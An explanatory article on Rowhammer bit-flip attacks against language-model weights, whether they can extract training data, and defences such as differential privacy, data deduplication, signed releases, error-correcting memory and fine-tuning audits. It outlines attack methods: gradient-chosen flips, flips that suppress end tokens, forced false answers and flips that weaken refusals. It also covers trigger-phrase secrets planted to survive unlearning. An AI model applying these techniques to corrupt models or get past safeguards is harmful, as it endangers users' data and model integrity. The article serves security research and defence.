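Computer memory (DRAM) stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell and arranges the cells in rows. Reading a row activates it, which slightly disturbs the charge in the rows beside it. Charge also leaks over time, so the memory has to refresh every row regularly. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the interval as 32 milliseconds for GDDR6, a type of memory used in many graphics processors (GPUs). If a program activates the same rows often enough between refreshes, a neighbouring cell can lose or gain enough charge to change its bit, which is called the Rowhammer effect. The program doesn't need to write to a cell to change it, so it can alter data that belongs to someone else.

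The size of the change depends on the number format. A 16-bit floating-point weight has one sign bit s, five exponent bits e and ten fraction bits f, and its value is normally

$$w = (-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-15}\times\left(1+\frac{f}{1024}\right)$$

*SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) gives the example of a weight of 0.5. Its five exponent bits are 01110, or 14. Flipping the first bit gives 11110, or 30, which changes the weight to 32,768. Flipping the sign bit instead gives −0.5, and flipping the last fraction bit gives about 0.5005. In bfloat16, a format with eight exponent bits that many language models use, flipping the top exponent bit changes 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A number that large often makes later calculations overflow, so the program fails.

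Weights stored as 8-bit integers are safer in this respect. Flipping the top bit changes a weight by 128 steps, and the scale is usually set so that the largest weight in the layer is about 128 steps from zero. A single flip can therefore change a weight by at most about the size of that largest weight.

### Choosing bits by gradient

A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has 128 billion bits, and most of them matter little. *Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that random flips do not disrupt language models, but its experiments used integer weights. In a 16-bit floating-point model, one in 16 random flips would hit a weight's top exponent bit, so such a model is probably more fragile.

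Researchers usually look for the most effective bits to flip by starting with the gradient of a loss that describes what they want the model to do. Multiplying a weight's gradient by the change a flip would make to that weight roughly estimates how much the loss would move. Each bit in a weight gives one possible flip, so a program can calculate the change from every flip. Guo and colleagues score a weight by multiplying the size of its gradient by the largest change that one flip could make. They allow only flips that keep the weight within its layer's normal range, which avoids program errors and makes the change harder to notice.

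Suppose a layer's weights run from −1 to 1. For a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.03, the largest permitted change is the sign flip, which moves it by 1, so it scores 0.03. A weight of 0.05 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.15, because flipping a middle exponent bit turns it into 0.8, a change of 0.75.

These scores are only a rough guide. The gradient estimates the effect of small changes to a weight, but a flip can change a weight by a large amount. The scores also don't indicate whether the loss would rise or fall. Guo and colleagues therefore test the 100 highest-scoring candidates one at a time and keep the flip with the greatest effect.

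### Loss of ability from one flip

Guo and colleagues tested seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights on multiple-choice questions. In bfloat16, the models originally answered between 53% and 77% correctly, and a single flip reduced each model's accuracy to zero. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the damaged models had evidently stopped giving valid answers. In each model, between 8 and 53 different flips were each enough to lower accuracy below guessing. When the researchers stored the weights as integers and flipped bits only in those integers, one model needed five flips.

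These are the best results from three runs, but the effect extends beyond the questions used to find the flips. In two models, the same kind of flip also reduced accuracy to zero on sentiment classification and maths problems.

Other experiments show more varied effects. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) selected 64 bits with each of five methods and flipped them one at a time in software. With one method, 62 of the 64 flips cut the accuracy of Mistral 7B by at least half. Only one flip did so in Llama 2 7B, and none cut the accuracy of Gemma 2 2B by as much as a tenth.

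Some flips made a model begin most of its answers with the same string, often a line break. One flip made "Thefe" the most common first token in Gemma's answers, which looks like a scanner's misreading of "These" in an old book. This does not show that the model leaked training text, because Wang and colleagues recorded only the first token of each answer, and a single token from the model's vocabulary is not a memorised passage.

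None of this damage helps extraction, because a model that can no longer answer simple questions is very unlikely to reproduce 50 tokens of training text exactly. Cruder damage, such as removing attention heads at random, also mostly destroys recitation. An adversary who wants to extract training data therefore needs a bit flip that leaves the model working.

### Endless output and "unintended leakage"

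Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BitHydra*, found bit flips that keep a model fluent but stop it from ending its answers. The flips change only the row of weights that scores the end token, which a model produces when its answer is complete, and make that token less likely. After one to four flips, each of ten models reached the 2,048-token limit on at least 90% of 100 test prompts. Llama 3 8B, whose answers had averaged 260 tokens, reached the limit every time after a single flip.

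Most of the printed examples are repetitive. One model keeps praising Paris, and another keeps listing the same countries. But Yan and colleagues also say that in several cases the long output revealed "internal system prompts or hidden metadata", which they call unintended leakage.

The paper's one printed example comes from Qwen1.5-1.8B. After explaining what a computer's motherboard does, the model wrote "You are a helpful assistant", followed by a longer instruction to complete a task faithfully and reason step by step, a question about how rocks break down, and an answer. Then it repeated all of this.

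The first sentence is a stock instruction that chat software often places before a user's message. If the software did so here, the model was only copying its input. The longer instruction is unlikely to be the system's own hidden prompt, because it comes with an unrelated question about rocks. It also contains the slip "User will you give you a task", which suggests that the model memorised a template from examples of instructions and answers. So it may well be training text, but *BitHydra* does not report comparing it with any training data or counting how often such text appeared. Yan and colleagues ask whether longer outputs leak more pretraining data and whether an attacker could choose flips to increase the leak, but they tested neither.

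Their own mathematics suggests that this kind of flip can do little for most memorised passages. Changing the end token's score leaves the ratio between the probabilities of any two other tokens unchanged. If the flips reduce the end token's probability from ε to ε′, the probability of any other token v becomes

$$P'(v) = P(v)\,\frac{1-\varepsilon'}{1-\varepsilon}$$

In the middle of a passage, the end token's probability, ε, is usually tiny. If it is 0.1% at every step, removing the end token makes a 50-token passage only about 5% more likely. The effect is large only where the model would otherwise have stopped. Suppose the model gives the end token a probability of 99% at the end of a paragraph and the true next word 0.8%. Without the end token, that word's probability rises to 80%, and the model can continue reciting the passage.

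Anyone who runs their own copy of the model can get the same effect without changing the weights, by setting the decoding program to ignore the end token. A fair test of leakage would compare the flipped model with the original run this way, and count the 50-token matches with training data in each model's output. There might be some matches, since ChatGPT began to emit training text after repeating itself at length. But when Llama 2 70B stopped repeating itself, it mostly produced nonsense.

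### From a chosen answer to an unknown secret

The attack in *TFL* controls output most precisely, making a model give a false answer to a chosen question. It searches for bit flips that lower the model's average loss per token on the key words of that answer.

The researchers tested two questions, about the first president of the United States and the highest mountain in the world. When the false answers were plausible, they needed 3 to 14 flips to change both answers in each of three models. The table shows how the choice of false answer affected Qwen3-8B in bfloat16. The last column shows the model's accuracy on unrelated factual questions after the attack.

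| Answer the attacker wanted | Loss before the attack | Flips needed | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Henry Harrison | 7.50 | 1 | 49% |
| "Sakiko" | 15.39 | 8 | 33% |
| Mount Chimborazo | 3.88 | 3 | 62% |
| "Mount Anon" | 14.09 | 14 | 36% |
| Harrison and Chimborazo | 5.69 | 4 | 48% |
| "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon" | 14.75 | 32 | 32% |

Producing an answer took fewer bit flips and did less damage when the model already gave that answer a relatively high probability. A nearly memorised passage would be an even easier target by this measure, because the loss is only about 0.1 if a model gives each correct token a probability of 90%.

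But the attacker has to know the passage already to calculate this loss, so the attack reveals nothing new. Guessing the passage doesn't help either, because the attack can also make the model output text it hasn't memorised. Eight flips made the model answer "Sakiko", although it had no basis for associating that name with the presidency. Similarly, an attacker who used a guessed phone number as the target could probably make the model output it whether or not it was right. The number of flips needed might help show which of several guesses the model had memorised, but the loss before the attack already provides that information.

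An adversary who doesn't know the secret needs a proxy objective that they can calculate and that also makes the secret more likely. They could use a few genuine records of the same kind, as fine-tuning attacks did to recover forgotten email addresses. Researchers have also shown that a few bit flips can weaken an aligned model's refusals, which might expose memorised text that alignment hides.

A proxy that works for fine-tuning may fail for bit flips. The adversary knows how much each flip changes a weight, but has to use the proxy to guess whether the change makes the secret more or less likely. Fine-tuning makes small changes to a very large number of weights, so it can help the adversary even if the proxy is wrong about many of them. With a few dozen flips, each error matters much more. The adversary also can't choose the size of a change, because the number format fixes it.

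The main experiments in *TFL* changed only the model's last layer, in which each row of weights scores one token. A flip there raises or lowers that token's score in every context. This helps an attacker who wants the model to write "William". But if one wrong token is blocking the recitation of an unknown passage, the attacker does not know which row to change, and a flip that helps with one passage may spoil others.

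Bit flips might still increase extraction. A flip that made a model slightly more likely to continue documents word for word might make many passages extractable at once. To find out, researchers would need to choose flips using one set of memorised passages and test them on another, with unseen text as a control.

### Who could flip the bits in 2026

An attacker needs a copy of the weights to choose bits by gradient. To flip those bits, the attacker must run a program on the machine that holds the victim's model, and that machine must have vulnerable memory. To extract training data, the attacker must also send prompts to the altered model and read its answers.

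Flipping bits in memory is mostly pointless for an open model, because anyone with the weights can change their own copy in software, by any amount, and prompt it without limit. Bit flips would matter more for a model that contains information the public version lacks, such as one that a hospital has fine-tuned on patient notes. The attacker usually has the public model but not the hospital's version.

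Some evidence suggests that bit flips that damage one model can also damage related models. Almalky and colleagues select bits using a public model with the same architecture, without the victim's weights or data. But when Wang and colleagues tested that selection method, no more than four of its 64 bits halved the accuracy of any one model. With another method, all 64 bits chosen on Llama 2 7B at least halved accuracy in three models that combine Llama 2 with image recognition. These results all concern damage, and a flip that slightly helps recitation would need to be much more precise and might not have the same effect in a model with different weights.

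Rowhammer attacks on GPUs have become far more powerful since *GPUHammer* (2025), which reported eight flips on an RTX A6000, a workstation card, and none on two other GPUs. The GPUThor attack produced between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, including the A6000. But only about one bit in 23,000 flipped on the most vulnerable card, and one in 118,000 on the least. An adversary who needs to flip a particular bit must get it stored in a vulnerable cell that flips in the right direction. Doing this for 30 weights is much harder than for one. *TFL* also describes physical flips, but on an older desktop processor with DDR3 memory rather than on the GPUs that usually run large models.

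Those GPUThor counts are for cards with error correction turned off. With it on, the memory repairs a single flipped bit, so most attacks on weights would fail. Lin, Qu and colleagues got past error correction on an A6000, but over several days they recorded 94 errors that the card detected and only one that corrupted data without being detected. A detected error shuts down every program on the card, including the model, within about 10 milliseconds. However, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *GPUBreach* that two cloud providers leave error correction off by default on cards of this kind.

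GPUs in large data centres mostly use a different type of memory, called HBM. The GPUThor attack caused no flips on the HBM cards tested, or on newer cards with GDDR6. However, Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Analysis of RowHammer in HBM2 DRAM Chips*, produced flips in an HBM2 chip in the laboratory, so HBM is not immune in principle. For now, the realistic targets are smaller models on workstation cards or ordinary computers.

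An adversary who can cause such faults has better ways to steal text than flipping weights. Wang, Boy and colleagues (2026), in *BlockJack*, corrupted the table that records where a server keeps the text of each user's current conversation. The model then answered the attacker using another user's conversation. This exposes private text from the other user's prompt, not training data. The paper's comparison of earlier attacks lists those that flip weights as threats to the correctness of a model's answers, not to confidentiality.

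The attack in *GPUBreach* uses bit flips to change the tables that control which parts of a GPU's memory a program may read. The attacker can then read all of the GPU's memory, including a language model's weights. With a private copy of those weights, the attacker would no longer need a bit flip that happens to make the model reveal a secret.

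## Defences and the limits they set

An adversary who alters a trained model can work only with what training left in the weights. Let D be the training data, θ the trained weights and θ′ the weights after tampering. If the adversary makes the change without access to D, then

$$I(D;\theta') \le I(D;\theta)$$

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This limit applies to bit flips, rounding and fine-tuning alike.

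Tampering with a model's weights can increase extraction by making stored text easier to elicit. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove that after a change made without access to the training data, no method can extract more than the best possible method could already extract from the original model with unlimited queries. Such a change can, however, raise the success rate of a fixed method, such as greedy decoding from a passage's true opening, from almost zero to one. Their example is a model that outputs a secret only after a special trigger phrase. If an adversary makes the model treat the ordinary opening like the trigger, the model outputs the secret, although its weights hold no more information than before. To rule out extraction, a developer therefore has to limit what training stores.

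### A guarantee that survives tampering

Differential privacy sets such a limit. Let A be a training algorithm that makes some random choices, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

$$P(A(D)\in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(A(D')\in S) + \delta$$

A small ε means the model would probably have turned out much the same without the record. The term δ is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed the limit ε sets on the ratio.

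Now let f be any change to the finished weights. The tampered model falls in S exactly when the original falls in the set of models that f sends into S, written f⁻¹(S). The definition already covers that set, so

$$P(f(A(D))\in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(f(A(D'))\in S) + \delta$$

If f involves random choices, the inequality holds for each choice and so for their average. *DP-MIND* (2026) states this as a general theorem, the post-processing property. The adversary can choose any f that does not use the protected record. They may know every other record, because D and D′ share those. But a developer who trains on the record again, for instance to unlearn it, needs a new privacy calculation.

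Private training protects even against someone who holds the model's parameters. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) treats this breadth as a drawback, since many deployed models expose only their outputs. But a developer needs this protection if the model's weights are public or might be stolen. Adding noise only to the outputs gives no protection against someone who runs the weights without it.

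### A four-digit code

Suppose that one training record contains a random four-digit code that appears nowhere else. An adversary whose model never saw the record has a one-in-10,000 chance of guessing the code. If κ is the chance of success without the record, the definition gives

$$P(\text{success}) \le e^{\varepsilon}\kappa + \delta$$

At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so the chance that a single guess is correct is at most about 0.03%, ignoring δ. At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, and the chance is at most about 30%. Training with either budget is differentially private, but only the first budget gives this code much protection.

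Longer secrets are safer at the same ε. At ε = 8, the limit is 0.3% for a random six-digit code and about three in a million for a nine-digit number. κ rises in proportion to the number of guesses, so an adversary allowed ten guesses at a four-digit code has a limit of 0.27% at ε = 1. Che, Xu and Yuan show that the bound holds however many prompts the adversary sends, provided the adversary makes a fixed number of guesses at the end.

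The guarantee does little to protect predictable secrets, because their κ is already high. In one of their experiments at ε = 1, an adversary with four guesses recovered a predictable secret 41% of the time. Blind guessing would have succeeded 35.5% of the time, so this result did not breach the guarantee. The same method limited recovery of a random secret with about a thousand possible values to 1%. An email address based on a person's name is closer to the predictable secret than to the random one.

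### Duplicates and sabotaged starting weights

The guarantee weakens if the secret occurs in several records. Removing k copies means changing the dataset k times, and each change can multiply the probability by e^ε. The limit becomes

$$P(\text{success}) \le e^{k\varepsilon}\kappa + \delta_k, \qquad \delta_k = \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, the chance of extracting a four-digit code is limited to about 0.5% if the code appears four times in the training data, and to 30% if it appears eight times. The second limit is the same as for a single copy at ε = 8. A developer can keep one person's repeated messages from raising the limit by counting all of that person's text as one record, but this does not help when several people quote the same secret.

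These are limits on the worst case, and ordinary private training usually leaks far less. Che, Xu and Yuan fine-tuned Pythia 410M with privacy budgets from 0.05 to 16 and up to eight copies of each canary. They scored memorisation on a scale of 0 to 1 by comparing models trained with and without the canary. At every budget, they extracted none and measured no memorisation. Without a privacy guarantee, the score rose from 0.007 with one copy to 0.552 with eight. At most of these budgets, the theoretical limit was too loose for this result to test it. However, they also built artificial algorithms that reach the extraction limit exactly, so no tighter formula can hold for every private algorithm.

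Sabotage before private training can bring a real model's leakage closer to that limit. The guarantee of DP-SGD, the standard private training algorithm, does not depend on the starting weights, so it still holds for a sabotaged pretrained model, as long as the saboteur did not have the victim's records. But with the weights Feng and Tramèr prepared, the calculated leakage approached the guaranteed limit. A hospital that starts from an untrusted model should therefore choose a privacy budget whose formal limit it can accept, even if tests on ordinary models suggest that a looser budget is harmless.

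The main drawback of training with differential privacy is a less capable model. In the 2018 tests, Carlini and colleagues found that private training was 10 to 100 times slower, and their best private model had a 10% higher test loss. Methods have improved since then, and *VaultGemma* (2025) describes an open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its developers detected no memorisation, but they acknowledge that private models remain less useful than ordinary ones.

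### Cleaning the data before training

No later tampering can recover text that a developer removed before training. Removing only the repeats is less drastic but protects less. Joshi and Smith (2025), in *Randomized Masked Finetuning*, compared two ways of doing this on 10,000 Enron emails, in which the most frequent address appeared 879 times. One method removes the email headers that contain repeated addresses. The other keeps the first copy of each address and replaces later copies with invented addresses of the same form. They prompted the fine-tuned models with 16,000 snippets of web text and counted the genuine addresses in the output.

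| Training data | Share of addresses extracted | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.308% | 6.43 |
| Headers with repeated addresses removed | 0.084% | 7.96 |
| Later copies replaced | 0.049% | 6.80 |

The paper reports reductions of 69% and 81%, slightly less than these averages imply. Replacing the copies worked better and raised perplexity by only 5.7%, compared with 24% for removing headers. But the attack was weak, extracting only about 75 of 24,480 addresses even from the unprotected model. Joshi and Smith did not alter the finished models' weights, so their results don't show how many addresses a tampering adversary could still recover. Removing repeats also offers little protection against data traps, which can record an input the first time it appears.

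Removing all personal details from the training data would prevent their extraction, but Shaaban and Elmahallawy note that detection software misses some and that masking the rest can remove context the model needs. Their alternative, pruning neurons after training, protected the data as well as masking did, with lower perplexity, when they pruned 3.2% of the neurons. Pruning defends against outsiders who send queries, and they exclude attackers who hold the weights. Such an attacker could fine-tune the pruned model to try to restore what it lost, as others have done with unlearned models.

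### Checksums and signed releases

A checksum, or cryptographic hash, is a short fingerprint of a file that almost certainly changes if any bit of the file does. In a signed release, the publisher lists the hash of every file and signs the list with a secret key. Signing is useful for models because users cannot tell by looking at the weights whether someone has tampered with them (Google, 2025). OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security group, has published a standard format for the signatures, and NVIDIA uses it for all the models it hosts in its catalogue.

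Signing protects against someone who swaps or edits a file after its release, including an attacker who steals a publishing account but not the signing key. It does not protect against a publisher who planted the data traps or backdoor, because that publisher's signature is valid.

Many users also run a file that the original developer never signed. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) studies models in GGUF, a format for running compressed models on local machines. A third party usually does the compression, so a signature on the original weights doesn't verify the compressed copy. The third party can sign the copy too, but that signature only identifies who made it. To check the copy against the original, a user has to repeat the compression and compare the results bit for bit.

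Liu and Tsai examined 198 popular repositories, and none recorded enough information to reproduce its weight files exactly. The main omission was the software environment, which affects how the program rounds numbers. In a trial on four repositories, they worked out two missing details, a compiler setting and the recipe for compressing each block of weights, and then reproduced seven of eight files exactly. A different compiler setting gave identical files on all the machines they tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06%, so the problem can apparently be fixed with little loss in model quality.

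An approximate comparison is much weaker than an exact one. Random edits to as many as 0.2% of the weights, or 14 million in a model with 7 billion, could pass for harmless differences between builds. The statistical test also missed a small targeted edit. Repeating the build exactly catches both kinds of edit, but it also reproduces any backdoor in the original weights.

### Faults in memory

A checksum of the weights file doesn't detect bit flips in memory because it only verifies the file on disk. The computer checks the file, copies the weights into memory and runs the model from that copy. A Rowhammer attack changes the copy but not the file, so the file still matches its checksum if the operator checks it again.

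Error-correcting memory is a direct defence against bit flips, although three or more flips in the same 16-byte block can escape it. On graphics cards with GDDR6 memory, error correction takes up 6.25% of the memory and slows programs by up to 10%. The attack by Lin, Qu and colleagues crashed a protected card about once an hour, which an operator would notice. The operator could look for an attack earlier by watching the count of corrected errors, but that count becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

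Other checks run while the model is in use. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) feeds the model a fixed test input of about 200 tokens after each user's prompt and compares the values in the model's final layer with a stored copy to detect changes. The check caught more than 94% of single bit flips and nearly all multiple flips, and added about 1% to 7.7% to the running time. With 1.9% to 5% extra memory, the system can also repair the damaged weights without reloading the model. An attacker who knew the test input could look for flips that the check misses.

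*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a secret key to hide checks in the least significant bits of compressed weights. Circuits on the chip verify each piece as it arrives from memory and hold back the results until the whole segment passes. In hardware simulations with a small Qwen model, this added 0.41% to the running time, compared with 1.95% for a more conventional design. Perplexity rose by less than 0.4% in the models tested. However, the method needs new circuits, so an operator cannot add it to an existing graphics card.

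Even with these systems, the rest of the server needs its own protection. The attack by Wang, Boy and colleagues exposes other users' conversations without changing the weights, so a check on the weights would not detect it. The developers of two affected serving programs proposed patches that check which user each block of memory belongs to.

### Screening fine-tuning jobs and filtering output

A company that sells fine-tuning can inspect a job before it lets the customer use the model. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave this task to a language model that could read the training examples and query the customer's model before and after tuning. They tested this auditor on five legitimate jobs and eight attacks that remove safeguards using individually harmless-looking examples. Basic moderation of the training data caught none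 of the attacks. With all its tools, the auditor detected the attacks in 56.2% of audits at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

That rate comes from 100 audits of the five legitimate models, so it amounts to one false alarm. When Egler and colleagues allowed no false alarms, detection fell to 6.2% with the same tools, though it was still 45.3% with a smaller set. Even a 1% false-alarm rate may be too high for a busy service. If one job in a thousand is malicious, a company that screens 100,000 jobs would catch about 56 of the 100 malicious ones and wrongly flag about 999 others.

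The attacks in this test aimed to make models answer harmful requests, not to extract training data. A customer who uploads Virginia Woolf's novels for tuning gives an auditor much less to notice than those attacks do. A more direct test would compare how much known training text the model reproduces before and after tuning. The auditor has access to both models and could do this, but Egler and colleagues did not try it.

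The company can also filter out text that closely matches a protected work. The filter still works when someone fine-tunes the model through the company's service, as it did with the tuned Gemini model, because the altered model stays on the company's servers. But someone who holds the weights can generate text without running the filter. A filter that looks only for exact matches also lets through copies with a few words changed.

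### Why a clean leakage test can mislead

Before releasing a model, developers often measure how much training text it reproduces. In the *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report, Google gives the share of outputs that match training data and says it observed no personal information in the matching outputs of its Gemini 2 models. These tests cover only the released models' responses to the test prompts, so they cannot show what the same weights would yield after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning later made Gemini 2.5 Pro recite long passages from novels.

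Che, Xu and Yuan deliberately built an extreme case by fine-tuning two models of about 1.5 billion weights to output a secret after a trigger phrase. The trigger recovered the secret at least 98% of the time, whereas the opening words of the document containing the secret almost never did. They then applied unlearning until a standard check indicated that the models had forgotten the secret. The trigger still recovered it every time in three of four runs, and 81% of the time in the fourth. None of the audits they compared caught every leak they had planted. Hiding a secret this way requires control over the training, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary models contain such secrets.

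An auditor who used only predictable canaries (planted test secrets) could easily mistake correct guesses for a leak. On a privately trained Pythia model, guessing from the context alone reproduced 32.1% of the more predictable canaries and none of the 39 least predictable ones.

A developer who plans to release weights should repeat the extraction test after fine-tuning the model on public text, after relearning if the model has been through unlearning, and after rounding the weights. Each test needs a control model that was not trained on the data. The highest extraction rate found, after allowing for guesses, is a lower bound, because another change to the weights might make more of the data extractable.
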